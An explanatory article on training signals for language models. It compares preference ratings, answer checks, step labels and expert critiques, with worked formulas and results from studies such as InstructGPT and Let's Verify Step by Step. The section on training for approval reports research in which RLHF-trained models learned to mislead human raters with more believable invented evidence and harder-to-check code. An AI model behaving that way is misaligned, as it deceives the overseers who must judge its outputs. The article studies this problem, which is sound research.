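# Expert critique of reasoning compared with preference ratings as a training signal for language models

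## What are preference ratings and expert critiques, and how does each train a model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a vast body of existing writing, then on feedback about its own output. The later stage affects how well it follows instructions, keeps to the facts and argues.

Much of that feedback takes the form of preference ratings, in which a rater reads two or more finished answers to the same question and picks the best one. In expert critique, an alternative, a specialist in the field reads the argument itself and identifies what is right or wrong in it and where, usually in words. The choice matters most for reasoning, because a model can reach a good answer through a bad argument. Many models now write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, and a critic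 can inspect it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a rule returns a number, and training shifts the program towards the actions that earned higher numbers. In a video game, the score can serve as the rule. Nobody has managed to write a comparable rule for a clear explanation or a sound argument. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the objective from people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviours.

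*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a full early account of the recipe for language models. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model tuned to do what users ask. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. All the training after that relied on comparisons.

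The model answered each prompt several times, and a contractor ranked four to nine of the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. Contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI had chosen the contractors using a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they identified harmful outputs. The test did not measure specialist knowledge. Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time.

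The next job is to turn the comparisons into something that can score an answer no person has read. That is the reward model: a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The usual way to fit it borrows a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

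The function σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance that the rater prefers A is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. In training, the reward model scores both answers in a comparison, the formula converts the gap into a probability for the rater's choice, and the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. It is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower, and the larger penalty produces a stronger correction.

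The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. No particular score therefore means "correct". The data don't show that an answer is correct either, because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred.

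Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. People rate none of these answers. To stop the model from drifting too far, the developers subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

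Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. Training penalizes an answer that has become much more likely than it was under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The recipe worked well enough that contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues report that the prompts behind the reward model were largely writing tasks, with 45.6% for free generation of text and 11.2% for brainstorming. The result is therefore weak evidence that the recipe works for proofs or diagnoses.

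Developers also use shortcuts such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Another shortcut, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without changing the language model.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model predicts raters' preferences imperfectly, and a language model trained hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Over-optimisation begins when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by replacing the human raters with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then optimised against the smaller ones. The true score rose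 and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With best-of-n sampling, the true score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's output has moved from the starting model's, and α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty rate above). The gain is αd and the damage is βd², so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

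Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model still gets high scores from the reward model on new examples, but those scores no longer reflect the actual goal. One common symptom is a long, confident answer that scores well but is unhelpful.

Adding comparisons improves training, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and that the true score improved with more data after that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no gain and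 risks harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 40%, ignoring the formula's constants. The experiments in both papers used a model in place of human raters, so the shape of the curve is better established than its numbers for real people.

The KL penalty is the usual defence, but it may help only modestly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result could depend on their settings.

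### Judging the answer and judging the steps

A preference rating can reflect anything the rater cares about, such as accuracy, tone, length or layout. When a question has a definite answer, developers can ask for narrower feedback. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives it on the individual steps of the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and built a reward model for each kind of supervision.

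An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is right. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to make a prediction after every step, but a program labelled the steps by comparing only the final answer with the answer key and giving every step the same label. If the answer matched, the program labelled even false steps as correct.

A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether each step is right. A program could not supply these labels, so Uesato and colleagues showed human annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it before it could reach the solution. Every step before the mistake counts as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect, so one mark labels a whole solution. The 1,560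 annotated solutions gave 9,856 step labels.

Other projects, including the public dataset PRM800K, ask annotators to label each step separately as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert stresses that this label records whether the step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path, so a true but useless remark can pass.

ORMs and PRMs are trained on solutions labelled independently rather than compared in pairs. Each outputs a probability of being correct, which has a fixed meaning that a Bradley–Terry score lacks. When training with the ORM, Uesato and colleagues had the language model write 96 complete solutions to a problem, then trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. With the PRM, they had the language model write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated this from there until the model reached an answer. The PRM can therefore reject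 a bad step before the language model builds on it, provided the PRM gives that step a low score.

### The forms of expert feedback

An expert, a person with specialist knowledge of the argument's field, can do more than mark steps as right or wrong. *Expert feedback* covers at least four kinds of work.

- A step label marks one step as correct, incorrect or neutral.
- A rubric score grades the argument against a written list of criteria, often with points for each; experts may write the list as well as apply it.
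- A written critique explains in words what is wrong or right, and where.
- A correction replaces the faulty passage with a sound one.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, distinguishes comments from edits and rewritten answers. A comment such as "the argument lacks evidence" describes a fault, but the model has to work out how to fix it. An edit or a rewritten answer gives the model a correction to imitate.

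Labels and scores are easy to use in the training methods described above because they are already numbers or close to it, but written criticism is harder. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) first separates the uses of criticism that train a model from those that don't. A user who writes "step 3 has an error" may get a better second attempt, but the model's parameters don't change, so later users won't benefit unless the criticism is also used in training.

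A developer can train a model on the full text of a critique by assembling triples of a question, a critique of the first attempt and a revised answer, then training the model to produce the revision with the critique in its input. A developer can also train a reward model to write a critique before it gives its score. Researchers use "verifier" for a model that reads an argument, names its faults and gives a verdict, though older papers use the word for any reward model that scores solutions. The simplest method is to reduce the critique to a score or a preference and run the ordinary pipeline, so a project that collects expert critiques has not necessarily trained a model on their text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that developers often do this and lose information that the annotators had supplied. Tayal and colleagues arrange such methods by how much they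 compress the feedback, with full critiques at one end, a single preference number at the other and process supervision in between.

### Three differences that experiments tend to mix

Comparing expert critique with preference ratings means comparing three things: what is judged (the finished answer or the steps that lead to it), the form of the judgement (a ranking, a score or written criticism), and who judges (a specialist, some other rater or a machine).

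Who gives the feedback, what form it takes, and what it judges can vary independently. A mathematics professor can give a ranking without comments, and a language model can write a page of criticism. A developer can also pair solutions that an answer key has marked right or wrong and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. Lambert classifies the result as a preference model, not an outcome reward model (ORM), although the solutions were judged only on correctness.

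Most experiments change only one of the three, and a result about one doesn't carry over to the others. If step labels from ordinary annotators beat answer checks, that is a finding about steps, not about whether specialists would have labelled them better. Changing just one isn't always easy. Uesato and colleagues compared outcome labels with step labels, but a program produced the outcome labels by matching text against the answer key, while people produced the step labels, so the judge changed along with what was judged. A study that compares crowd workers' rankings of answers with specialists' written notes on steps changes all three at once. The model trained on the notes may well do better, but nobody could tell which change was responsible.

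In many recent papers, the "expert" is a stronger language model. A model is cheap to use, doesn't get tired, and may be a very good judge. But results obtained this way are evidence about that model's judgement, and they apply to human specialists only to the extent that the model agrees with them.

### A right answer by a false step

Suppose someone asks a model whether the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, in which each term is one divided by a square number, has a finite value. The model generates the following argument.

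1. Every term in the sum is positive.
2. The terms shrink towards zero.
3. Whenever positive terms shrink towards zero, their sum is finite.
4. The sum in the question meets both conditions.
5. Its sum is therefore finite.

The answer is right, but a mathematician would see at once that step 3 is false, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … are positive and shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit. A model that learns step 3 will get questions about series like this one wrong. Uesato and colleagues call a right answer reached through a wrong step a trace error. In the best earlier system they cite, 14.0% of the solutions with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step.

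A preference rating depends on what the argument is compared with. Raters will prefer the five-step argument to one that concludes the sum is infinite, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to arguments like it, including ones that repeat the false step 3. If the alternative is a sound but longer proof, a rater who misses the flaw may well choose the shorter text. A rater who catches it will choose the sound proof, but the training data records only that choice, not whether the reason was the false step, the length or the tone. The reward model needs many more comparisons to distinguish these causes.

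An answer check compares "finite" with the answer key and returns "correct". An ORM trained on that result learns to rate all five steps favorably. The check is easy to run and accurately measures whether the answer matches the key, but it gives this flawed argument the same mark as a valid proof.

Step labels find the fault. Under the first-mistake scheme, steps 1 and 2 count as correct and steps 3, 4 and 5 as incorrect. If the annotator labels each step separately, step 4 becomes correct, since the sum does meet both conditions. Step 5 is awkward: the statement is true but nothing now supports it, and two careful annotators could reasonably disagree. Either way the training signal lands on step 3. It does not include a reason, so the model has to infer from other examples what was wrong with the step and what should have stood there. (A rubric could come to much the same thing in points,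 say two out of two for the answer and none out of three for a valid test of finiteness.)

A written critique can supply the rest. The mathematician might write that step 3 fails for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … because what matters is how fast the terms shrink. The critique might add that the argument is easy to fix, because 1/4 is less than 1/(1×2), 1/9 is less than 1/(2×3), and so on. Those larger fractions add up to exactly 1, so the whole sum is below 2. This critique locates the error and provides a counterexample, the missing idea and the material for a correction. Writing it takes someone who knows the subject several minutes, while choosing between two texts takes a few seconds. If the developer converts the critique to "4 out of 10" before training, the model receives only that score.

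## Why might preference ratings fail to teach sound reasoning?

Critics make two complaints about preference ratings. The first is that a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much, so it loses information even when the raters are perfect. The second is that raters may pick an answer that sounds right over one that is right. The first problem calls for a more informative format and the second for better raters, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

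### What a ranking leaves out

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue against the preference-rating format in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, adds no new skills and only changes when the model uses the ones it has. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies, which they call circuits, and post-training as learning to route each question to one of them. A maths problem might go to a strategy that answers directly or to one that keeps checking its work. The assumption is still debated, but they cite some evidence for it, such as the finding that models already show reasoning habits before post-training.

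A model cannot recognise the ideal strategy for every question. It sorts questions into a limited number of internal categories and has to use the same strategy for every question in a category, so it needs the one that does best across the whole category. Finding that strategy requires weighing large gains on some questions against small losses on others, but a ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another.

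The smallest example has three questions and three strategies, and a model that can't tell the questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. Utility is a number for how good an answer is, all things considered. The example has two adjustable quantities, α and β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, these utilities fit it:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won |
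|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

C is the best strategy overall, but it never comes first on any single question. A flawless rater who compares every pair on every question makes nine comparisons, and A wins the most. A strategy's number of wins is its Borda score, named after a voting rule that elects the candidate with the highest score. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues build on showed that standard RLHF makes the same choice as this rule. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the nine comparisons gives rewards of about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the model towards A and give up 23% of the utility it could have had. More data wouldn't help, because further comparisons would repeat the same nine results.

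Zhao and colleagues then prove that no training method that sees only rankings can avoid this problem in general, however many rankings it sees and however accurate they are. For any such method and any pretrained model with m strategies, there is some set of utilities for which the trained model falls short of the best model obtainable from the same start by a factor of at least the order of √m. The proof requires that possible questions far outnumber both the strategies and the internal categories. The result holds even if the utilities for each question lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

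The proof fixes the rankings first and chooses the utilities afterwards. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equal groups of questions that the model cannot tell apart. In each group, a different strategy ranks first and the others follow in a fixed order. From these rankings, the training algorithm produces a mixture of strategies, in which at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies must have a share of 10% or less. Now suppose that this strategy is worth nearly 1 in the group where it ranks first and every other strategy is worth almost nothing there, while in the other nine groups every strategy is worth about 0.01. The rankings are unchanged. The trained model averages at most about 0.019, while a model that always used that one strategy would average 0.109, nearly six times as much.

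Voting theorists call this kind of shortfall "distortion". *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines it for language models as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. Zhao and colleagues distinguish their result from earlier ones in which the loss comes from disagreement among raters. They treat the questions as the voters, so the loss remains even when all raters agree.

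The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that damaging utilities exist, but not that proofs or diagnoses have them. It also applies only if the model cannot tell questions apart. A model that could tell them apart would use the best strategy for each question, and rankings are enough to identify that strategy.

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they disagree reveals the size of the gap between two answers. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, since developers can rarely verify that raters' inconsistency follows the formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* also warns that real comparisons may not fit such a scoring model. If raters instead choose A over B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is utility, doubling both utilities leaves the probability unchanged, so the data can't show which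 questions matter most. For this case, Zhao and colleagues prove a worst-case loss that grows in proportion to m rather than √m.

### Why careful reasoning loses comparisons

A model backtracks when it stops partway through a problem, flags an earlier step as possibly wrong and tries again. Backtracking makes every answer longer but helps only when the first attempt has gone wrong. It therefore resembles strategy C, which is rarely the best way to answer a particular question and rarely a disaster. Zhao and colleagues argue that many good reasoning habits, including checking results and correcting errors, share this pattern.

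Researchers used Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google language model, to classify the backtracking in answers from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. They found that the vast majority served no purpose. Their explanation is that R1 learned to backtrack as a general policy because it can't tell in advance when backtracking will be needed.

To test how answers with and without backtracking compare, they took 50 questions from two benchmarks and found one correct answer of each kind for every question. Gemini 2.0 Pro then picked the better answer in each pair, following the labelling instructions of Ouyang and colleagues in one condition and a simple request to choose in the other. In both conditions, it favoured the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. But the rater was a language model, so the result may not hold for people, and they did not train a model on the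 choices in this test.

The design also leaves out the cases where backtracking is worthwhile, because both answers in every pair were correct. When the direct answer is wrong and the careful one is right, a competent rater will choose the careful one. The effect of training therefore depends on how often the direct answer is wrong. Suppose the direct strategy is right on 70% of questions, the careful one is right on all of them, and raters prefer the shorter answer when both are right. The direct strategy then wins 70% of the comparisons even though it is less accurate. On problems so hard that the direct strategy fails more than half the time, the careful strategy wins most comparisons, and the rankings favor careful reasoning.

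None of this is a reason to prefer specialists to other raters, or to judge steps rather than answers. A professor's ranking, like a contractor's, omits how much better one answer is than another. An accurate score for each finished answer would supply that information without anyone criticising the steps.

### Raters who trust a confident tone

The main evidence about the raters is a few years old. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of the time. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting of information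 in the prompt had much smaller effects, so a text could contain them and still score well.

In a further experiment with 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They call these annotations "expert", though they were not specialists in the texts' subjects. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive texts. The correlation between how assertive a text seemed and its overall score was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. We can't tell from this correlation alone whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers simply seemed more assertive.

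Asking raters for more detailed feedback may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these down for irrelevance, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its specific faults. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training knowledgeable raters and giving them precise instructions with several examples could reduce this effect.

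The study is limited as evidence about reasoning because its tasks required little argument and its overall ratings were scores rather than choices between answers. It also included no controlled training experiment. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality, but the two models differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

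### Does training on approval teach persuasion?

If raters overlook errors in a convincing argument, RLHF could train a model to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other solved programming problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare how often raters approved outputs with how often those outputs were correct.

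Thirty-five freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering judged the answers about the passages. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the text. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. For 250 questions in each task, the raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

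The training used three kinds of reward, only one of which relied on preference ratings in the strict sense. This "general" reward came from a reward model fitted to people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. The "task-specific" reward came from a model trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments about such passages. For programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded any output that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that the students relied on a few simple tests.

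| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models still invented evidence, but made it more believable, and their arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement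 learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later examined the experiment's code and concluded that the passage task had been close to impossible. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. If the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

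Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward experiment with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and some smaller changes, including having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the harmful pattern in the original must also have depended on the older model or some other detail. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups, although they found that the code had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

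*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but they disagree with Wen and colleagues about how much this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues' figures are probably too high for developers whose raters can check the answers. Neither group tested arguments that raters can't follow, but the figures may be more accurate there, since a rater who has the full text of a proof but doesn't understand it is not much better off than one who never saw it.

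### Richer ratings and better instructions

The format problem has some easy partial fixes. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. In the three-question example, suppose a gap in utility of less than 0.3 counts as a tie and a tie counts as half a win. C's score becomes 4.5, A's 3 and B's 1.5, so the best strategy now ranks first. The fix works only where coarse judgements such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable" are enough.

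Adding a small number of scores to a large number of rankings can also limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory theorem showing that the number of scores needed grows only as (log m)², and that these scores keep the loss within a constant factor however many strategies there are. The scores could be as simple as flags on especially poor answers, or the strength-of-preference marks that developers commonly discard. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred models trained on preference magnitudes, and that these models did better on preference-based benchmarks. This supports the criticism of rankings as a format, but it's weak evidence about reasoning because preference-based benchmarks don't test whether an argument is sound.

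Developers can also tell raters what to reward, for example by asking them not to penalise backtracking. Zhao and colleagues accept that this can work when somebody already knows which habits are useful. Backtracking is now a familiar example, but in a field where nobody has identified the good habits yet, developers don't know what to tell raters to reward.

If specialists are harder to impress with a confident tone, using their preference ratings would reduce the errors that Hosking and colleagues found, but the ratings still wouldn't record how much better one answer is than another. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so their results can't show how much a better rater would have helped.

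Preference training has a good record in teaching models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so neither complaint means that it fails everywhere. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the format mainly penalises strategies whose value shows up only across many questions, and those strategies matter more for solving multi-step problems than for following an instruction.

### Preference training on reasoning tasks

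Recent experiments show that preference training can improve reasoning under some conditions. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), without human judgements, to Nemotron-8B, which could already reason well. In one experiment, they paired solutions to maths problems from two related models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's solution as preferred, without checking whether either was right. Training on these pairs helped about as much as training on solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a checker had sorted into right and wrong. Training Nemotron-8B only to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between the paired solutions.

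Preference pairs for reasoning usually rank a solution with a right final answer above one with a wrong answer. This is a crude guide to the reasoning, since Uesato and colleagues found that right answers sometimes rest on wrong steps. Lee and colleagues tested how much the correctness of the final answers matters by training on all four combinations of right and wrong answers, drawn from the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before this training, 73.0% after training that preferred right answers to wrong ones, and 71.9% after training on pairs in which both answers were wrong. Even training that preferred wrong answers to right ones raised its score.

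Lee and colleagues infer that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That is plausible, but because preferring wrong answers produced a gain, it might instead be that almost any training on solutions of this kind helps a little, whatever the labels mean. The differences are also small, with 1.1 points between the best and worst combinations.

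Lee and colleagues' last experiment is more informative. In place of an expert, the language model GPT-OSS-120b scored solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities: correct use of the facts in the problem, a sensible overall plan, steps that follow from one another, accurate calculation and no padding. For each quality, they trained only on the pairs with the widest gap in score. Selecting by whether the steps follow from one another worked most consistently. Training on as few as 5,000 selected pairs matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500, and 1,000 pairs gave gains of up to 2% on easier mathematics and 2.32% on harder problems.

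These gains are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' theorem, which limits how close rankings can bring a model to its best possible performance but allows improvement up to that limit. They show that pairs carry useful information about reasoning when a person or model has examined the steps before choosing the pairs. A developer could therefore pay specialists to check the reasoning and still train only on which solution they preferred. Lee and colleagues did not test human preferences, so it is unclear whether raters comparing finished answers, as they ordinarily do, would produce equally useful pairs.

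## Does judging each step work better than judging the final answer?

Two experiments, published in 2022 and 2023, tested human annotators' labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still use the data from the 2023 experiment.

Both experiments compared step labels with a program's check of the final answer, not with preference ratings. Tone and length don't affect an answer check, and running one takes very little effort once an answer key exists. This makes answer checks hard to beat for getting right answers, but they don't assess the reasoning, so step labels can more easily beat them there. Better results from step labels than from answer checks therefore don't show how step labels would compare with a careful rater's preferences.

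### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters. They defined process supervision broadly, counting both step labels and imitation, which meant training the model on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. In the outcome version, they prompted the model with five worked examples, had it write many solutions to each training problem, and then trained it on those that ended in the right answer. They repeated this cycle up to five times.

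The model got a similar share of final answers wrong after imitation (22.3%) and after answer-based training (23.5%). But among solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 11.4% after imitation and 19.8% after answer-based training. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model with answer-based training wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubled the 6 to get the right answer.

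Uesato and colleagues then used reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. They added up the scores of the solutions that gave the same final answer, picked the answer with the largest total, and output the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

| Training of the language model | Reward model that chooses | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step (range) |
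|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| ORM as the reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Imitation, then answer checks | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Imitation, then ORM as the reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Imitation, then PRM as the reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

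The paper emphasises the gap between training on answer checks alone (12.4%) and imitation followed by training with the PRM (3.8%). This gap is poor evidence for step labels, because the second model had also learned from human-written solutions. A model that learned from the same solutions and then trained on answer checks reached 3.7%.

A fairer test keeps the language model fixed and changes only the reward model. When solutions were selected with the PRM instead of the ORM, wrong final answers fell from 14.8% to 14.1% and wrong steps from 4.4% to 3.5%, differences too small to mean much. Even this test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the step labels. The 1,560 annotated solutions made a small training set, so Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from a copy of the ORM, which had already trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems.

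The ORM did well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. Using the ORM as the reward, with no human-written solutions beyond the five in the prompt, reduced wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that these findings may not extend beyond mathematics, where a bad step usually spoils the answer. In other fields, a bad step can improve the result. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

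The error rates are uncertain. Two annotators checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model, and each range runs from the errors both found to the errors at least one found. The range for answer checks alone overlaps every other range in the table. The annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

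Annotators agreed about the first mistake 92% of the time (kappa 0.915) on the training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong. Wrong final answers usually result from a clear-cut mistake. Annotators disagreed mainly about right answers with doubtful reasoning, which checking only the final answer would miss. Carelessness is unlikely to fully explain these disagreements, because the annotators were the 21 of 91 candidates who had passed a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions.

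At first, Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step, but found the task hard to specify. Annotators sometimes stayed too close to the reference solution when the model was following a different, valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to measure agreement between two corrections.

### Competition problems in 2023

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder benchmark, the competition problems of MATH. Their published dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had.

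The labels came from contractors, who each had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting the main phase. This was only an entry requirement, so it doesn't show how often the contractors were right, though the researchers kept testing them and removed those whose quality slipped. The contractors knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped labelling a solution at its first wrong step. Because the experiment used screened raters, it provides no evidence about specialists.

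Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a reward model picks a correct solution. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what a language model would learn from step-based rewards.

To compare whole solutions, they had to turn many step judgements into one score. They multiplied them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the PRM's probability that the first step is correct, and so on through all T steps. The product is the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step can be enough to give a solution a low score. The product also penalises length slightly, since twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids the length penalty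 and worked almost as well in practice.

For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and the PRM picked one. Its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% under the lowest-probability rule. The PRM could pick a valid solution even when GPT-4 rarely produced one, as with a problem asking for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which GPT-4 got right about once in a thousand attempts.

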